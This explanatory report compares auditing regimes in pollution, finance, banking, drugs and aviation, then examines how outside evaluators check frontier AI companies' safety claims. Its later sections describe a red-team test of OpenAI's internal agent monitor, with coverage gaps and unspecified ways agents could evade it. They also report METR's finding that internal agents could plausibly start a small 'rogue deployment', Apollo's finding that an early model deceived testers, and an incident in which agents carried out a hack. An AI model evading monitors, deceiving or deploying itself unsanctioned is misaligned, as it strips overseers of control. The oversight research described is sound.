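The new system also closed nearly 70% of the average gap between the auditors' readings and the re-checks. Audit firms that worked in both systems at once reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement came from the change in incentives and not from more honest firms signing up.

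About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, or about a fifth of the typical spread between readings. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the research network behind the study, reports a 28% reduction. Most of the reduction was in water pollution. Part of the estimated effect comes from a few control plants with extremely high readings. When the researchers capped those readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

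The dirtiest plants made almost all the cuts in pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. This fits how the regulator punished plants. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in over 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit therefore risked little if its auditor reported honestly.

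The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Two comparisons offer clues, though the researchers didn't randomise either one. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect pay, and auditors in the old system became more accurate after a surprise re-check.

Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015, using software that gives officials and auditors no discretion. According to 3ie, which helped fund the study, the state also adopted set fees and re-checks. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* reports that India's national audit rules of 2025 also assign auditors at random. But Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) notes that the rules leave the method of payment to later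 guidelines.

### Supervising financial auditors

In financial auditing, the US let companies keep hiring their own auditors but put a supervisor over those auditors. Accounting firms had largely supervised the profession themselves, by reviewing each other's work, until Enron, an energy company that had hidden large debts, collapsed in December 2001. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other work. Andersen staff had also shredded Enron documents while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, was making inquiries.

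In July 2002, after another huge fraud at an Andersen client, WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit body under the SEC that registers auditors, inspects their work and can fine them. A levy on listed companies and brokers funds the board, so it doesn't depend on the firms it inspects. The act also gave the choice of auditor to independent directors instead of managers, and banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit.

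The board inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. It counts an audit as seriously deficient if the auditor signed the opinion without enough evidence to support it. The four largest firms' combined rate of seriously deficient audits fell from 26% in the 2023 inspections to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025, according to Flook, in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*. In 2025, Deloitte and EY each had 5%, PwC 9% and KPMG 13%. The next two firms, Grant Thornton and BDO, had much higher rates of 33% and 34%. Inspectors also found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they examined, as Bloomberg's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports.

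The PCAOB (2026) points out in its report on Deloitte that a deficient audit does not necessarily mean the company's accounts were wrong. Its inspectors examine the auditor's files but don't audit the company again, whereas the re-checkers in Gujarat measured the pollution itself.

George Kramer, who worked as a lawyer at the board for 12 years, doubts the latest figures. In *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), he calculates that the earlier trend would have led to a rate of 14% to 17%, and that such a large fall had only about a 1 in 14,000 chance of happening by luck. The SEC had meanwhile cut the board's budget and replaced all but one of its members. Kramer suspects that some firms persuaded the board or the SEC to remove findings, but admits that this is speculation, because the law keeps the process secret.

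EY, whose rate fell from 28% to 5%, told CFO Dive that it had considered its earlier rate unacceptable and had focused on improving. The calculation about luck doesn't show whether audits improved or inspections became softer. The poor results for BDO, Grant Thornton and the brokerage auditors suggest that inspections didn't soften for everyone, but they also fit Kramer's suspicion that the largest firms had special influence. The board could help settle this by publishing how many findings it dropped between draft and final reports.

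### Comparing the remedies

Limits on how long an auditor can serve the same client are meant to stop the two from becoming too close. Three former SEC chairmen asked Congress to make companies change audit firms regularly, but it declined. The DSA allows ten years in a row. In Gujarat, a three-year limit did not prevent widespread false reporting, probably because a firm that had to leave one plant still wanted the next to see it as lenient. Rotation also wastes what an auditor has learned about a complicated client. A fixed term during which the client can't dismiss the auditor may protect independence better than a maximum term.

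*Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) calls acting as both auditor and consultant a serious conflict of interest, since auditors may end up judging their own advice or protecting a more profitable consulting contract. The DSA bars an auditor from selling related services to the platform for a year before and a year after the audit. Such bans are worth having, but the company still pays the auditor's fee, and for a small firm with one big client that may be enough to compromise the audit.

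Random assignment and a set fee address that problem. An auditor gains nothing by pleasing a client that can't rehire it, and it can't win work by cutting its price below the cost of a proper audit. The audited company can still pay. Plants in Gujarat now pay a fixed amount for their audits, but they can't choose the auditor or make the payment depend on the result.

Re-checks make it risky for auditors to lie or skip the work. If the regulator re-checks a fifth of readings and always recognises a false one, an auditor can expect to lose by falsifying a reading when the penalty is more than five times the gain. Gujarat let each audit team audit up to 15 plants a year. At that re-check rate, a team that falsified one reading at each of 15 plants would have a 3.5% chance (0.8¹⁵) of avoiding detection.

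Liability can be a strong deterrent, but only if someone can prove that the auditor was wrong. The threat of being struck off did little to deter auditors in Gujarat while hardly anyone was checking their work. Very heavy liability can reduce the number of audit firms. Andersen lost its clients after prosecutors charged it with obstructing justice, which left four dominant accounting firms instead of five. Fear of being sued can also lead auditors to give no conclusion, as Albert suspects has happened under the DSA.

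In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Miles Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" for AI, modelled on the PCAOB. This nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. They also want disclosure of auditors' financial ties, standard contract terms that make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people moving between AI companies and audit firms. They call for urgent work on making auditors less financially dependent on the companies they audit.

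A supervisor of this kind can compare auditors across many clients and notice if one never finds a problem. But it has to find skilled staff and resist pressure from the industry and the government, and Kramer's doubts show how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether it has done so. The PCAOB at least has to publish its inspection reports, which let Kramer see the sudden fall. An AI equivalent should have to publish its reports too. It should also repeat some of the auditors' tests, because well-kept files can support a wrong conclusion.

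### Private auditors, public inspectors or researchers

The main arguments for private auditors are speed and expertise. The Tony Blair Institute's *Online Harms* (2020) argued that no British regulator could hire enough specialists to examine the largest platforms continuously. It proposed auditors whom the regulator would register and supervise. Private firms can pay higher salaries, work in several countries and learn from many clients. Using them also keeps officials at a distance from the systems that decide what people can say and read. The institute acknowledged that auditors would have to balance their duties against their clients' wishes and their own interests.

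Public inspectors have no client to lose, and they can demand documents, enter buildings and punish a company that refuses. They answer to the public through courts and elected governments. Under India's national rules, if a private auditor and a government official disagree, the official's report prevails, according to LiveLaw's *Green Audits*. Yet Gujarat's court had introduced private audits because government inspections seemed to be failing. The regulator was responsible for about 20,000 plants, and its inspectors could not watch them all.

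Researchers can ask questions that nobody anticipated when writing a contract or law. If many teams have access, a company can't secure a favorable result from all of them by influencing one, and each can correct the others. Nobody hired Fabio Giglietto to check Facebook's data, but he found that half of its American users were missing from it. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence argued that outside evaluators can bring more depth, breadth and independence than companies that "write their own tests". However, researchers have no obligation to examine a dull but important claim every year, or to finish before a product launch.

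Researchers who take no fees from a company may still depend on it for access. In a discussion of *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, someone from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, called this "pretty concerning". The commenter added that Redwood could survive being shut out by the developers because it does not rely much on official relationships with them. A legal right of access would make other groups less dependent on companies too.

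In Gujarat, private firms did the routine work, academics re-checked a sample, and a public regulator could close a plant. That division suits technology companies too, because each group does what it is best placed to do. Public money could help pay for it. The European think tank interface wants the EU and its members to fund outside assessors of AI through grants and competitions, and to build up government testing bodies. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* argues for independent funding because many assessors are small and could easily become dependent on the companies they assess.

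### What audit firms are asking for

The demand for AI auditors is growing faster than the rules for them. Six AI companies have agreed under a White House accord to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Illinois has made audits of AI developers compulsory, but *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026) says the profession that would carry them out does not exist.

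Two audit firms responded to the accord in November by calling for rules on their own industry. Avani Desai, chief executive of Schellman, pointed out that the accord does not specify who may conduct an assessment or what independence requires. She warned that a firm could help design a company's safety controls, agree to a narrow scope and then issue a favourable report (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). She wants minimum qualifications, transparent methods, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent quality reviews. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN argued in *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) that a credible market would also protect careful auditors from cheaper, careless ones.

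Both firms sell audits, as Desai's article discloses, so they stand to gain from rules that increase demand for accredited auditors and keep newcomers out. That doesn't make them wrong, and Gujarat's old prices, which were too low to pay for proper measurements, are good evidence for Sullivan's point about undercutting. But Gujarat's old system also had qualifications and certification, and most of its auditors' particulate readings were still conveniently below the limit. Desai's four standards would leave AI companies free to choose and pay their auditors, which is the part of the system that Gujarat changed.

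### When no instrument can measure the truth

The Gujarat result supports combining random assignment, set fees, re-checks and pay for accuracy. Duflo and colleagues argue that each depends on the others. Without re-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still do little work, or accept a secret payment from the plant. Without random assignment, an auditor would still profit from a reputation for leniency.

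Re-checks worked because a second person with the same equipment could measure the same chimney and expect a similar number. A second team can check some claims by technology companies in the same way, by recounting a sample of moderation decisions or repeating a safety test on the same version of a model. But no instrument can measure whether a platform has done enough to protect public debate, or whether a new AI model is safe enough to release. Two competent auditors might disagree in good faith. If their pay depended on agreeing, each would try to guess what the other would write, and both might settle on the company's own view.

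Random assignment and set fees need no such measurement, so they could still remove the reward for leniency. But the small number of qualified auditors makes random assignment harder. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, while three accounting firms carried out 17 of the first 19 DSA audits. Excluding firms that have other contracts with the company might leave only one or two to draw from. An auditor also needs far longer to understand an AI developer than a textile plant. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year when the business takes a long time to understand.

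A supervisor could partly replace re-checks by planting faults. It might arrange for a company to add false entries to a copy of its moderation log, or to train a test model to misbehave in rare circumstances, and then see whether the auditor reports the problem. This would measure the auditor's skill and effort. It would also test the auditor's honesty, provided the auditor couldn't tell a planted fault from a real one. The few employees who knew about the fault would therefore have to keep it secret from the colleagues dealing with the audit.

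## Which checks from other industries carry over?

Banks, drug companies and aircraft makers, like technology companies, know more about their products than their regulators do. Banking supervisors re-inspect the models that banks use to calculate their own safety margins. Medicines regulators can re-analyse drug trials patient by patient. The US aviation regulator lets some of Boeing's own staff certify its aircraft. These checks have caught serious errors and missed others, and that record helps predict how well similar checks would work on a recommendation feed, a hiring algorithm or a frontier AI model.

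### Banks' own risk models

A bank must hold enough capital, mostly shareholders' money and past profits, to absorb losses on its loans. The amount depends on its risk-weighted assets, which count a risky loan more heavily than a safe one:

risk-weighted assets = sum of (size of each loan × its risk weight)

A €100 million loan with a risk weight of 50% adds €50 million to the bank's risk-weighted assets. Under the international minimum of 8%, the bank needs €4 million of capital for the loan. Large banks may set the weights with their own models, which estimate how likely borrowers are to default and how much the bank would then lose. If a model underestimates either figure, the bank can hold less capital, so supervisors must approve models before banks use them.

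In 2016 the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, began re-examining models that supervisors had already approved. The ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) describes 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks. Every team used the same data requests and testing tools. Specialists then compared the teams' reports, so that similar faults at different banks led to similar findings.

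The teams recorded more than 5,800 faults, about 30% of them serious. The ECB concluded that banks could keep using the models, but it restricted their use in 74% of its 253 formal decisions. It estimated that these restrictions, together with model changes it approved during the review, would raise the risk-weighted assets covered by the inspected models by 12%, or about €275 billion. With a minimum capital requirement of 8%, banks would need another €22 billion of capital.

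The review changed the banks' figures, but this does not prove that the new figures are right. The ECB was also assessing its own project. It attributed some of the faults to unclear rules and to national supervisors interpreting them differently, so the total is not a count of misconduct by banks.

Models of rare events were harder to check. Suppose a model puts the yearly chance of default at 1% when it is really 1.5%. Among 10,000 small borrowers, the model predicts 100 defaults and inspectors see about 150, which is hard to explain by chance unless a recession hit many borrowers at once. Among 100 large companies, the model predicts one default, and even at the true rate, about 22% of years would have none. For some loans of this kind, the ECB imposed cautious limits instead of relying on the bank's estimate. International rules agreed in 2017 go further and stop banks from modelling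 the losses on some of them.

### Data from drug trials

Drug companies usually pay for the trials that decide whether they can sell a drug. One safeguard is advance registration, in which a company publicly records what a trial will measure before it enrols any patients. Without this, a company could measure many things and report only the best result. If a useless drug is tested on ten unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% risk of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is:

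1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

Registration lets readers notice if the company later reports a different outcome or never publishes the trial. Leading medical journals have required it since 2005. In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large, publicly funded US trials on heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, when the main US register opened, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. Registration probably contributed to the fall, but ordinary treatment had also improved, which left new drugs less room to help.

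Regulators can also request the raw data, meaning each patient's individual records, and redo the company's analysis. The US regulator routinely receives this data. The EU system did not routinely require it in 2022, according to a European Medicines Agency (EMA) announcement republished by TranspariMED. EU regulators can already request the data, and a reform proposed by the European Commission would make companies submit it with every new application, according to an interim EMA report.

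In September 2022 the European Medicines Agency (EMA) began a pilot on clinical study data covering about ten applications. EMA's *Clinical study data pilot* (2024) lists three uses for the data: checking whether a drug works, studying how its effects depend on the dose, and choosing which trial sites to inspect. EMA's *Follow-up on the clinical study data pilot* (2025) reports that by June 2025 the agency expected to ask companies fewer questions and make better use of inspections, and that early experience matched these expectations. But the companies volunteered, so the pilot is weak evidence of how the method would work with a reluctant company.

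At a trial site, inspectors can compare the drug company's data with the hospital's records. If the company reports that a patient's tumour shrank, the hospital's scans should show it. The hospital may be earning money from the trial, but the drug company did not write the hospital's records. Inspectors can use the raw data to choose which hospitals to visit, such as one whose patients all have nearly identical blood pressure.

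### Boeing staff as certifiers

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an aircraft's design before airlines can fly it. The law lets the FAA delegate much of this work to the manufacturer's employees, who know the aircraft best. Regulators in other countries also delegate. Boeing's "authorised representatives" stay on the company's payroll but are supposed to act for the FAA.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, new software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes how the FAA delegated more of the certification work to Boeing over time, from 28 of 87 tasks in 2013 to 79 of 91 by November 2016. The delegated work came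 to include safety documents on MCAS that the FAA had originally kept for itself. About 45 FAA employees, 24 of them engineers, oversaw some 1,500 Boeing representatives.

In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who replied said they had felt undue pressure. The committee also found that representatives had not passed on important information. Four of them knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and had called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. The committee found no evidence that any of the four had told the FAA, but the rules did not require Boeing to share the result.

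In 2021 the US Department of Transportation's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, concluded that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It also found that Boeing's arrangements did not give its representatives enough independence. The Republican-led Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests even during the work to recertify the aircraft after the crashes. Committees led by opposing parties both concluded that Boeing had too much influence over checks on its own aircraft.

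The FAA meant to delegate mainly low-risk and familiar work. But in 2013, Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might lead to more certification work and pilot training. One of the authorised representatives agreed. A regulator that relies on the company to identify what is new may never look at the riskiest part.

In July 2026 the FAA decided to let Boeing resume certifying that each new 737 MAX and 787 is safe to fly, which is a separate step from approving a design. Boeing and government inspectors had done these final checks in alternate weeks since September 2025, with similar findings (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). The similar findings are reassuring, but Boeing knew which weeks were its own. The FAA would learn more by re-checking a random sample of the aircraft Boeing had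 passed, as the re-checkers did with factory readings in Gujarat.

### What the tools depend on

The three industries' experience suggests five conditions for these tools to work, one of which is an agreed measure. The ECB could compare predicted defaults with real ones. It often told banks to change a calculation where the rules were precise, but only to document and justify their choice better where the rules let them design their own approach. Auditors of large platforms also tended to check paperwork when the law was vague.

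Approval is also of little use if the product changes afterwards. A pill sold next year contains the same drug as the one in the trial. But in March 2016, Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the aircraft's stabiliser, and the FAA officials who let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual did not learn of this until after the first crash. Banks need permission for major changes to their models, and 81 of the ECB's 200 investigations also examined such requests. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that an AI audit can become misleading within days or weeks. It proposes that each audit list its assumptions and expire automatically when one of them no longer holds.

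A regulator with the power to withhold permission can wait until the company provides enough evidence. Boeing's largest 737 MAX could not enter service until the FAA approved it in October 2026, after thousands of hours of test flights, according to OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026). The ECB can restrict a bank's model immediately and withdraw permission if the bank misses a deadline. Under the DSA, by contrast, the service is usually already running while the Commission builds its case. Waiting can also cause harm, since patients may go without a useful drug.

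Inspectors also need repeated access. The ECB found faults in models that had already been approved. Finally, inspectors must be able to redo the company's work. The FAA could have examined MCAS more closely, but it had too few experienced engineers. An international review found that the FAA had assigned only two technical staff to each Boeing aircraft programme, and that some were new to the job.

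### Applying the conditions to algorithms and AI

| Tool | Main conditions | Recommendation feed | Hiring algorithm | Frontier AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | Agreed measure, stable product, power to withhold permission | Fails: it changes constantly, and its overall harm has no agreed measure | Needs changing: set a pass mark and re-approve major updates | Needs changing: approve each major version, with cautious limits for rare dangers |
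| Repeated inspection with standard tests | Agreed measure, repeated access, ability to redo the work | Needs changing: test specific claims instead of overall harm | Transfers as it is | Needs changing: inspect after every major update |
| Raw data for re-analysis | Ability to redo the work | Transfers as it is for experiments on users | Transfers as it is | Transfers as it is for safety tests |
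| Inspection of original records | Repeated access, ability to redo the work | Needs changing: compare company logs with users' own copies | Transfers as it is | Needs changing: have an outside laboratory run tests and keep the records |
| Advance registration of tests | Agreed measure, power to reject unregistered tests | Needs changing: compare the register with internal experiment logs | Needs changing: let an outsider choose the period the data covers | Fails: the developer can rehearse in secret |
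| Certification by company staff | Agreed measure, ability to redo the work | Fails: staff have no agreed standard to apply | Needs changing: have outsiders re-check a random sample | Fails for new dangers that outsiders do not yet understand |

Re-analysing raw data is the check that carries over best. Platforms test new features on randomly chosen users, much as a trial gives a drug to randomly chosen patients, so a regulator could re-analyse the results in the same way. Viewing histories can be as sensitive as medical records, but a secure environment can protect both. For an AI safety test, the raw data would be the questions, the model's complete answers and the scores. A checker with access to the same version of the model could also repeat the test, whereas a medicines regulator can hardly repeat a trial on thousands of patients.

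Advance registration would be much weaker for AI models than for drug trials. A drug company can't easily run a large trial in secret, because doctors and patients take part in it. But a few engineers at an AI developer could run a safety test privately, see the result, and then register the same test as if they had never run it. An outsider could prevent this by writing new questions and keeping them secret, but that would be an independent test, which doesn't need a register.

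Checks from other industries carry over best to hiring algorithms, because there is a simple measure of their bias and because employers and applicants keep their own records. The main obstacle is legal, since New York's law sets no passing score and lets employers use an algorithm without anyone's approval. Even an approved algorithm could start to treat groups differently if the mix of applicants changed, so inspectors would still need to check it again.

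The ECB's treatment of rare defaults is probably the most useful precedent for frontier AI. If a model causes no disaster in its first year, that is little evidence about a danger that might occur once in a hundred years. A regulator could make cautious assumptions until the developer has better evidence, as the ECB did with some loans. But the ECB had centuries of banking and many past defaults to draw on. Nobody has a comparable record of AI disasters, so the regulator's assumptions would depend much more on judgement, and developers could reasonably object that an overcautious regulator was blocking useful products.

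Speed is another difficulty. The ECB's review took about five years, and more than 40% of the corrections it ordered had deadlines of 12 to 18 months. An AI company might replace its model before the deadline. Inspectors would need to automate the routine tests and reserve visits for things that change slowly, such as how managers decide whether to release a model.

*Frontier AI Auditing* also draws lessons from penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their computer systems and find weaknesses. Their method suits frontier AI because it doesn't need an agreed measure of safety. A tester who gets a model to help with a forbidden task has proved that its safeguards can fail, though an unsuccessful attempt is much weaker evidence that they work.

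### Do these comparisons flatter the older industries?

One objection to using these industries as models is that their own checks have failed. Supervisors had approved the bank models in which the ECB found thousands of faults, and the FAA had certified the 737 MAX. *Frontier AI Auditing* accepts that other industries are not "gold standards" and cites other failures, including contaminated baby milk that put thousands of Chinese babies in hospital in 2008. It also concludes that audits have a poor record of detecting deliberate fraud, as Volkswagen's success in official tests suggests.

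The objection is a good reason not to copy any of these systems whole. It is a weaker argument against individual tools, because the failures often occurred where one of the five conditions was missing. For example, the FAA did not redo enough of Boeing's work, and the same weakness would be at least as dangerous in AI. Still, the five conditions come from a few well-known cases, and it is easy to find a missing condition to blame once you know how a case ended.

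Good safety records are also limited evidence that these checks work. Only one passenger died on US airlines from 2010 to 2018, but airlines and manufacturers have their own strong reasons to prevent crashes, which are impossible to hide and frighten customers away. A recommendation feed might slightly harm millions of people without any of them knowing the cause. Its owner would have less reason to fix the problem, and investigators would have no equivalent of a plane's wreckage to examine. Aviation's rules might therefore prevent much less harm if applied to social media platforms.

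## How are the safety claims of frontier AI companies checked today?

Frontier AI companies claim, for example, that a model can't give useful help with a cyberattack, or that they monitor the AI agents their own staff use. (An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, such as by writing and running code.) The outsiders who check these claims in any depth are mostly small groups that the company has invited, and it decides what they see.

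*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and colleagues, reports that in December 2025 most evaluators had only the access of an ordinary customer. The few with more access usually worked under confidential contracts, so the public rarely learned how long they had or whether the company could stop them from publishing. Companies describe outside tests in system cards, the reports they issue with new models, but some don't name the evaluator.

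### What evaluators received in 2025 and 2026

METR, the nonprofit evaluator, has published an unusual amount about its terms:

| METR's work | Time | What METR saw | Company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by its models | Published October 2025 | The full report, internal documents, written answers, staff interviews | Anthropic redacted its own report, and METR commented on the redactions |
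| Risk assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | One month, February to March 2026 | Each company's most capable internal models, and information on their use and monitoring | Companies could redact their own information or withdraw, but not veto the report |
| Test of OpenAI's monitoring of its agents | Three weeks, July to August 2026 | Code, monitor settings, internal documents, about a dozen staff | OpenAI withheld some details |
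| Investigation of a hack by OpenAI's agents | Six days on site, published August 2026 | Evidence of what the agents did and how they reasoned | OpenAI could redact |
| Study of how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Eleven weeks, August to October 2026 | Internal performance and staffing data, about 15 interviews | Anthropic could redact any non-public information |

Less is public about the other main evaluators, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both are government bodies that test some models before release. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes a few projects in which government institutes tried deeper access, such as to internal documents and a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). The UK institute and Anthropic also tested secure hardware meant to let each side protect its secrets during an evaluation,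 but only on small systems not in commercial use.

Apollo Research, a British group that tests whether models deceive people, received an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in 2025 and advised against releasing it. Anthropic published this advice in the model's system card and said it had largely fixed the problem in later versions, which only a test of the released version could confirm.

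METR had more editorial freedom in its assessment of the four companies than in its earlier work, when some companies required approval of its evaluation reports. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it hard to shut down.

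But any of the four companies could have left the project without the public finding out. If six companies start an assessment and the two with the worst results leave, readers will see four fairly good results and have no reason to suspect that any are missing. METR also admitted that its need for good relationships with the companies affected which redactions it challenged. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions. METR relies on donations rather than company fees, but it depends on the companies for access, and they also give it free use of their models.

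METR has still published some blunt criticism. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic report on the risks of automating AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, and METR objected to the survey's sample size and question framing.

Anthropic's next such report, in August 2026, shows what an evaluator can gain from seeing a private version. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from Anthropic's figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

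Anthropic's public wording matched its estimate, but readers couldn't tell how close the estimate was to two or how uncertain Anthropic was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR's own estimate, from an eleven-week study, was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the measured figure as 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR took no payment, but it also did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

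Outsiders can't fully check METR's reasoning either. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. This reason is legitimate, since publishing methods for faster AI research would help competitors and might also increase the risks METR was studying. METR could at least say that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether its own findings depended on that evidence. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, which they usually don't when a company publishes its own results.

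### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to describe how much confidence an audit can justify. An auditor at a higher level sees more and relies less on the company's word.

| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Answers and chain of thought from several versions of a model, some internal information, a few key staff | Most of what the company says, including that staff follow its written policies |
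| 2: moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some internal workings of the main systems, safety documents, samples of logs, decision records, staff from several teams | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
| 3: high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models, training data, computing records, any process or decision | That the monitoring equipment works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
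| 4: very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, the hardware itself, unannounced inspections by several independent teams | That nobody has an evasion technique unknown to the designers, or has broken well-studied cryptography |

A level 1 auditor might report that they tested a model for three weeks and found no evidence that it could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. This resembles limited assurance in financial auditing, and according to the paper, some professions would not call it an audit. The auditor could miss an ability that takes skill to bring out, or a model the company didn't mention.

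At level 2, the auditor repeats some of the company's safety tests and checks that the model tested is the one customers get. This could reveal that the company had published only its best results, or had tested a special version, as Meta did for the Llama 4 leaderboard. But a level 2 audit would probably not uncover a determined fraud.

The paper treats level 1 as the best of current practice. It recommends level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible. The paper suggests that level 3 might become feasible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, but only with large investments soon, and it calls both dates uncertain.

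The paper counts METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the first level 1 audits. Three of the paper's authors work for METR, so this is not an independent judgement, but the published review fits the description. METR describes asking Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions on which its assessment would depend. It also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. METR could not publish the answers to the checklist, and has acknowledged that its methods would not withstand a developer who tried to game the review.

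METR's review led Anthropic to revise its report. An earlier version of the review listed six significant problems and 17 minor ones. The final version listed three significant problems and nine minor ones, partly because of Anthropic's revisions. METR agreed with the report's main conclusion that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low.

METR's work later in 2026 went beyond level 1 in some ways. Its eleven weeks of work at Anthropic, which included interviews and internal data, were closer to level 2 in length and depth, but covered one question rather than the company's safety practices as a whole. At OpenAI, METR had unusually deep access to a single system, but for only three weeks.

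### METR's test of OpenAI's monitoring

OpenAI uses an AI model to review what its internal agents do and flag signs that an agent is misaligned, or acting against its developer's intentions. People then examine what the model flags. David Rein of METR and Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research tested this system inside OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026.

Visitors could read OpenAI's internal code and documents and the instructions given to the monitor. *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the visitors had an escort on site and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. These conditions are strict but reasonable for people who can see the code of a company that many would like to hack.

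Rein and Kaufman wanted to know how much of the agents' work the monitoring system covered and whether an agent could disable or mislead it. They estimated that 75% to 94% of the work done by agents running on OpenAI's strongest models was eligible for monitoring. For internal agents using Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the figure was 99.2%. But a fault in the system had left about 10% of the eligible Codex activity unreviewed from May to July. When the test began, the system also did not cover the reinforcement learning stage of training.

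Even a very accurate monitor can't catch bad actions it doesn't review. If a monitor catches 90% of the bad actions it reviews, and bad actions are spread evenly, it will catch about 68% of all bad actions at 75% coverage and about 85% at 94% coverage. It would catch a smaller share if agents misbehaved more often in unmonitored activity.

The two researchers also found several ways an agent could have avoided the monitor. They could not check whether any agent had ever used one of these. OpenAI withheld some details from the public account, which is sensible because those details could help someone exploit the weaknesses. OpenAI's researchers and security staff received a 61-page internal report (Rein and Kaufman, 2026, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*).

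OpenAI told METR that it had fixed every flaw affecting the safeguards it uses in practice. Its staff had already spotted the fault that left Codex activity unreviewed and corrected it during the visit. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published a week after METR's account, describes several layers of monitoring, including probes of a model's internal activity, an AI reviewer and an agent that investigates suspicious cases. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

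METR and Redwood have not checked these changes. They tested the system as it stood on or before 21 July, so the evidence that the gaps they found have been repaired comes only from OpenAI. A second visit could settle whether the repairs worked, and it would probably take less time because the evaluators already know the system.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

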